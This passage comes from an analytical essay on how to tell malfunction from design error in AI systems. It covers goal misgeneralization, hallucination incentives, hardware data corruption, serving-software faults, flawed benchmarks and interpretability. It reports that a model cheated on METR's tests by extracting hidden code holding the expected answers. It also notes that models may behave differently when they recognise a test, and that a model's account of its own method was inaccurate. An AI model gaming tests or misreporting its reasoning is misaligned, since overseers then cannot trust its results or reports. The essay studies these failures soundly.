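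This objection works better against claims about meaning, which are Cojocariu's main concern, than against claims about function. Breeders chose sheepdogs by watching them work, and a dog that herded badly might have lived comfortably as a pet. Herding is still the function of the sheepdog's instinct, even though the breeders set the standard. The Mars example shows only that a system can keep its function after its surroundings change, as a healthy animal does when moved to the wrong habitat.

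Cojocariu's question about what training selects for is harder to answer. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that a bridge opened in 1932. She will prefer an answer that gives this date, and tuning will make such answers more likely. Training directly rewards her approval, which goes with truth only as far as she can judge it. The frog's snapping at small, dark, moving things is ambiguous in the same way. If a part's function is its most immediate effect, as Fagerberg and Garson hold, tuning may produce parts whose function is to win approval. If function instead depends on what explains why the arrangement succeeded, as Millikan holds, there is a better case that their function is to produce true answers, at least on subjects where the raters were usually right.

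Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's internal states may represent features of the world for which people have no concepts, because its training was so unlike human life. An engineer might then know that a part has a function without being able to say what it is. It is also unclear, when a system combines a model with a search engine, a stored memory and other programs, whether to ascribe functions to the model, to one of the other components or to the whole system.

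### The agent that ran past the coin

Developers' intentions and training can point to different standards even in a simple game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network trained to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. Reaching the coin earned a reward, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

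The researchers had intended the network to collect coins, so by their standard it failed. But the hardware was sound, the training program worked as written, and every copy of the trained network would have run past the coin. The error was in the design, specifically in the set of training levels. The failure became much less common when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of those levels, which supports this diagnosis.

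It is less obvious what training selected for, because running right and reaching the coin always went together. Only the coin brought the reward, so one could say that running right was for reaching the coin, just as snapping is for getting food. On this view, the network failed to perform its function in the altered levels because its surroundings were unsuitable. If only the nearest effect counts, the function was to reach the end, and the network still performed it. On either view, nothing in the network was broken.

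A user judges the network by what she wants from it. It would disappoint someone who wanted coins, but good results with the coin at the end would not have justified her in expecting good results with the coin elsewhere. It met the needs of researchers looking for an example of a competent network with the wrong goal.

A copy of the network would malfunction if something damaged it after training. Suppose a storage fault changes some of its weights, and its character starts falling into pits that other copies jump over. An engineer could discover the fault by comparing the copies, as she would with a damaged processor. She could repair the damaged copy by reloading the original weights, but reloading would not change the behavior of the network that ran past the coin.

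### Confident wrong answers

Language models sometimes state invented facts with complete confidence, which developers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training and testing make hallucination likely without any mysterious fault.

Part of their explanation concerns pre-training. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then by their argument a model fresh from pre-training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Such a model produces probable text, and a date is a probable continuation of "her birthday is".

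The rest of the explanation is that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday, with about one chance in 365 of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who prefer versions with high scores will therefore tend to keep versions that guess.

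Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then:

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with an 80 per cent chance of being right earns an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. A guess with a 60 per cent chance averages 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so the model scores higher by answering "I don't know". The same reasoning applies to the impala deciding whether to run.

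A model that confidently invents a birthday makes an error by the standard in its developers' documents. All undamaged copies of the model share the tendency to invent, so this is a design error rather than a malfunction. The design includes the choice of scoring rule, which a developer can correct without assuming that anything in the model is broken.

A model's wrong guesses may be part of the behaviour that training selected. Training that rewards guesses favours guessing because some guesses are right, and wrong guesses come with it, just as false alarms come with a tendency to flee from lions. But a model may also have been tuned for truthfulness. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a tuned model fails in one of its functions when its output does not fit the facts. Different stages of training may therefore have given the same model conflicting functions,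 producing likely text and producing true text. Garson accepts such conflicts in living things, but accepting them does not settle which function an engineer should test for.

For that decision, the developers' documents are more useful than the training history. A developer who discovers that training has rewarded guessing changes the scoring rather than concluding that the model ought to guess. Nobody can overrule selection this way in biology, because the heart had no designer who wanted it to do something else. When a trained system has a specification, its selection history is better suited to explaining why the system departs from it.

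### Diagnosing a model

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) describes AI failures in the language of psychiatry, listing 32 "disorders" with names modelled on medical diagnoses. Watson and Hessami offer the list as an analogy and do not claim that AI systems have minds that suffer. The disorders include inventing facts, excessive moral caution, and fitting answers to a user's feelings at the expense of accuracy. In some more speculative ones, an AI system abandons the values its makers gave it.

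These descriptions mostly assume a standard based on what developers intend and users need. A model is too cautious only relative to how cautious somebody wanted it to be, and a model that abandons its makers' values by definition departs from their intentions. Judging models by their training history would often lead to a different conclusion. If raters liked flattering answers, a flattering model is doing what training selected for. A firm selling a companion chatbot might even want some behaviour that a firm selling legal research would call a disorder.

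Jerome Wakefield's account of mental disorder requires a failed mechanism as well as harm. An AI system that invents legal cases can do harm, but the harm does not show that any mechanism has failed. Psychiatric names are still useful for recognising patterns in AI behaviour, just as doctors could recognise fevers before they knew what caused them. But "disorder" suggests that something in the individual system is broken and that the system itself needs treatment. If one copy of a model starts inventing cases and other copies with the same weights and instructions do not, an engineer should look for a damaged file or a faulty server. If all the copies do it, she should look at what the training rewarded.

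## Testing whether an AI system's cognition works as intended

When a chatbot starts giving worse answers, the fault may be in the chips, in the software that runs the model, or in the behaviour the model learnt in training. Suppose it answers an English question with a few words of Thai. A chip may have miscalculated, a program may have picked the wrong word from the model's list of candidates, or the training text may have mixed the two languages. The user would see the same reply each time. Engineers have exact standards for chips and most software, so they can test these much as they would in any other computer, but the learned behaviour is harder to test.

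### Faulty chips in training

Training a large model can use thousands of chips for months, and a few of them may calculate wrongly without warning, as Google's mercurial cores did. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how such errors affect a model, using 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's hardware tests. They trained a model on each one and an identical model on a healthy server at the same time. They fixed the order of every calculation so that healthy servers gave exactly the same results and any difference had to come from a hardware fault.

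Engineers usually monitor training by watching the loss, a measure of the error in the model's predictions. During pre-training, the loss on the faulty servers was almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's. One server's weights matched the healthy server's exactly for 450 steps and then quickly began to drift. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, although some servers made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only sets off the drift, and that training then enlarges the difference.

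Different weights are not necessarily worse weights. A developer who changes the random seed, a number that here fixes the order of the training examples, also gets a different model, and nobody thinks that model is broken. The researchers therefore took a finished model, Mistral 7B, and trained it further on six sets of multiple-choice questions, a step called fine-tuning. They then compared the effect of a faulty server with the effect of a new seed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the sets:

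| Where the fine-tuning took place | CosmosQA | OpenbookQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.3 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Healthy server | 90.8 | 83.8 | 87.5 |
| Healthy server, new seed | 89.5 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| Faulty server 11 | 90.6 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| Faulty server 6 | 0 | 84.7 | 0 |

Server 11 made the most errors. In a separate measurement, nearly 3 per cent of its values in one of the model's main calculations were wrong, yet the models fine-tuned on it did about as well as those from the healthy server. In the same measurement, fewer than two in a billion of server 6's values were wrong, but two of its models scored zero. Guessing among four options would get about a quarter right, so these two models had probably stopped giving usable answers. The researchers traced the zero on CosmosQA to a sudden jump in the loss near the end of training. Models on two other servers had similar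 jumps earlier and had time to recover.

Ma and colleagues conclude that, apart from such collapses, the faults changed a model's answers no more than a new seed did. The CosmosQA results fit this conclusion, since the new seed changed 6.7 per cent of the answers and server 8, for example, changed 6.2 per cent. The results on ScienceQA, a set of school questions, fit it less well. The new seed changed 14.6 per cent of those answers, but at least six faulty servers changed more, one of them 21.5 per cent. One alternative seed is also rather little evidence on which to base the comparison.

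A model that collapsed because a chip malfunctioned during training is hard to classify as a case of either malfunction or design error. If the developer copies the finished weights, every copy has the defect, just as every early Pentium had the division error. Comparing the copies would therefore not reveal it. The developer could find it by comparing the model with one trained in the same way on sound chips, but that means paying for the training twice.

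Catching the errors as they happen would take fewer resources. Ma and colleagues tried a check related to Freivalds's that multiplies each matrix product by a column of ones, but it flagged frequent errors on only one of the faulty servers. The check has to tolerate small discrepancies from ordinary rounding, and many of the errors may have been small enough to pass as rounding. Others may have occurred outside matrix multiplication. Testing may also have changed how the chips behaved. One server gave wrong results at every training step when the researchers compared results once per step, but very rarely when they kept interrupting it to compare intermediate results. They think the interruptions caused fewer errors by reducing the load on the chips.

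In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) instead caused errors deliberately, by flipping bits in the numbers going into matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Computers store these numbers in something like scientific notation, and only errors in the exponent did measurable harm. Misreading 3 × 10² as 3 × 10²⁰ is much worse than misreading it as 3.1 × 10². Errors were most damaging in the part of the calculation that works out how to change the weights.

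In the smallest model, repeated errors raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61. Training without errors had reached 3.61 between 3,000 and 4,000 steps earlier, in a run of 10,000. The researchers then had the training program check for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes and repeat the latest step after each one. This brought the loss back to 3.50 and took about 1 per cent more time. However, they had switched off the artificial errors during the repeated steps, whereas a real chip might make the same mistake again. Because the method looks for sudden jumps, it may also miss the slow drift that Ma and colleagues observed.

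### Faults in the software that runs a model

After a model is trained, other programs decide which server handles each request and turn the model's output into text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in such programs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August, affecting 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. After a routine change in how the company spread its traffic, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. The second fault, a wrong setting, occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, such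 as Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English question.

The third fault was the hardest to find. A separate program picks each next word, usually from among those that the model rates most probable. Anthropic's program used a shortcut to find the most probable words, but a fault in the compiler sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong candidates. An earlier patch had hidden the problem until engineers removed the patch, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

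The engineers could still be certain this was a fault, because finding the largest numbers in a list has a definite right answer, and the same code gave that answer on ordinary processors. The model's weights were unchanged in all three cases. Whether Claude itself malfunctioned depends on what counts as part of Claude, as with the calendar program that relied on an out-of-date file.

Anthropic had been testing its models throughout, but its tests did not show the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so one wrong word may not spoil the final answer. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The scores were noisy too, which can hide a rare fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80 per cent of a 500-question test right, but only 40 per cent of any questions that go to the wrong server.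 If 0.8 per cent of the questions go there, its expected score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone could easily move it by one or two points.

The company has since added a check for unexpected characters, much as Facebook's engineers added the 53rd power of 1.1 to their tests after a processor core miscalculated it. The company also decided to run tests continuously on the systems that serve the public.

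A fault in the spring of 2026 looked even more like a mental one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the text that the model receives at each turn. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but the program mistakenly kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Claude could probably still use the text it received as well as before, though a doctor who saw these symptoms in a patient would suspect a memory problem.

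### Wrong answer keys

If the chips and software are sound, only the model's learnt behaviour remains to be tested. The developers' documents give only a loose standard for this behaviour, so most tests use narrower tasks where someone can define success, such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem. Even for these tasks, the reference answers have often been wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems based on real faults in published programs. A model reads a description of the fault and changes the program, and hidden tests check the result. Software engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. They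 found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of those problems. Some tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular name for a new function. Others required fixes for additional faults that the description left out.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems that the engineers examined, which they had chosen because the model struggled with them. That is still about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that repaired every fault exactly as described might have scored only about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

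The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Given a few words of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmer's repair exactly. It also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the program had introduced it. A pass on such a problem is evidence about what the model has read.

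OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

Mathematics tests can also contain errors, even though their answers don't depend on what a programmer had in mind. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the research organisation, which runs the benchmark, corrected 135 problems in June 2026 and removed 12 more, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. A test with a faulty answer key can therefore rank models fairly well even when its scores are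 a poor measure of how good they are.

In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that people would check them before it published new scores. The human check matters because an answer key that only AI systems had corrected might contain the mistakes that the next AI system is likely to make. OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

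One way to test a system without an answer key is to ask for a proof that a computer can check. Epoch AI has compiled 68 unsolved problems in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean can check a proof even if nobody knows the solution beforehand, but the problem must first be translated into Lean correctly. An AI system translated 18 of the 68, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain. A wrong translation would be a specification error, and even a valid proof could then solve a different problem from the one intended.

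### Three results for one model

Even when the answer key is right, testers may disagree about what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model has a time horizon of two hours, for example, if it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

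These figures differ because they measure different things. An employer who wants a program written by permitted means should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do unrestrained might be interested in how well it found the hidden code, though the task was supposed to measure a different skill. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. METR thinks the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might also have changed the result.

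METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and its set of tasks was already close to the limit of what it could measure. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so a horizon of 270 hours would be based on very few tasks close to that length. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. It says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

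### A dementia test for language models

A test may have correct answers and a clear scoring rule and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about tests of language models and warned of weak links between the tasks and the abilities they are said to measure. If a model can pass a test of "reasoning" by remembering similar questions, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) evaluates 56 tests with a method that psychologists have long used. Scores on two tests of the same ability should agree closely, and more closely than scores on tests of different abilities.

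An early example shows how a test designed for people can work badly on AI systems. In December 2024 the *BMJ*'s Christmas issue, which is known for light-hearted research, published a study in which Roy Dayan and colleagues gave several language models the Montreal Cognitive Assessment. GPT-4o scored 26 out of 30 and just passed. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. All the models did badly at tasks such as drawing a clock. Dayan and colleagues concluded that nearly all of them showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that older versions, like older patients, tended to do worse.

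Critics correctly objected that the test was made for people and that an older version of a model has not aged. GPT-4 had not lost an earlier ability to draw clocks, and an unchanged copy of it would do no worse years later. In a person, a badly drawn clock suggests damage because most healthy people of the same age can draw one, but there is no population of healthy language models for comparison. In the memory task, recalling five words is more like reading them off a list, because a model normally receives the whole conversation so far as part of its input. If a model failed this task, there would be a fault in it or in the software around it, but there is no reason to expect the fault to resemble early Alzheimer's disease.

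### Copies, resets and repeated runs

Testers can make exact copies of a model and give each one the same question, which no doctor can do with a patient. Unlike a patient who takes the Montreal test twice, a model that starts a new conversation has no record of the previous one, unless the software stores it. Before its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had run one model 64 times on each problem. That many attempts can show whether a model fails a problem every time or only sometimes, which a single attempt cannot.

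Copies also let researchers change one thing about an AI system while keeping everything else the same. In April 2026 Anthropic suspected that something in its standing instructions to Claude was making Claude worse at programming. It removed the instructions one line at a time, reran the tests each time, and found that a line asking for shorter answers had lowered the score on one test by 3 per cent. A psychiatrist who suspects that a new job is making a patient forgetful can't compare him with an identical patient who doesn't have the job.

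Starting a new conversation doesn't remove what the model learnt from its training text, including the answers to a published test. Copies with the same weights share learned faults, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The lack of a fault model is more serious. Developers know many ways a model can go wrong, such as inventing facts, flattering the user and cheating on tests, and they can test for each one. But they compiled this list mostly by noticing failures, and nobody knows what is missing from it, so the coverage of the tests is unknown, as it is with tests for people.

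Testers also cannot assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. One reason is that ordinary engineering changes can hide faults. When Claude Code was deleting its own reasoning, for example, an unrelated change in how the program displayed that reasoning hid the fault in most of the sessions that Anthropic's engineers tried. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

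### Reading a model's internal states

A tester can record every number inside a running model, which is far better access than any brain scanner provides, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal patterns estimated the approximate total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combined these results to get 95.

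The researchers also checked their interpretation by changing the patterns. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas became active and the model answered Austin. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This test is much more precise than forcing a transistor to stay on and seeing which games still start, because the researchers had predicted what the change would do.

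However, their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and it works on a simplified stand-in for the model that can leave things out. It also shows only what the model computes, so we still need another way to determine what it should compute.

A model's explanation of what it did can be wrong, so researchers can't simply ask it instead of examining its internals. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added the two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one, but they had found it using a different method. The model had presumably learnt to explain addition from people's explanations, and learnt to do addition separately.

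Lindsey tested such self-reports more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025. He recorded the internal pattern that goes with a concept and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. With the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

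Lindsey could check the model's reports because he knew which concept he had added, whereas a psychologist who asks a patient what he is thinking about usually has little to compare the reply with. The low rate of false reports suggests that the model was not just guessing. But it missed the concept about four times in five, and an artificially added pattern may be easier or harder to notice than a fault that arises in ordinary use. A developer who relied on the model to report its own faults would be worse off than the air force instructors, whose trained pilots usually noticed their hypoxia in time.
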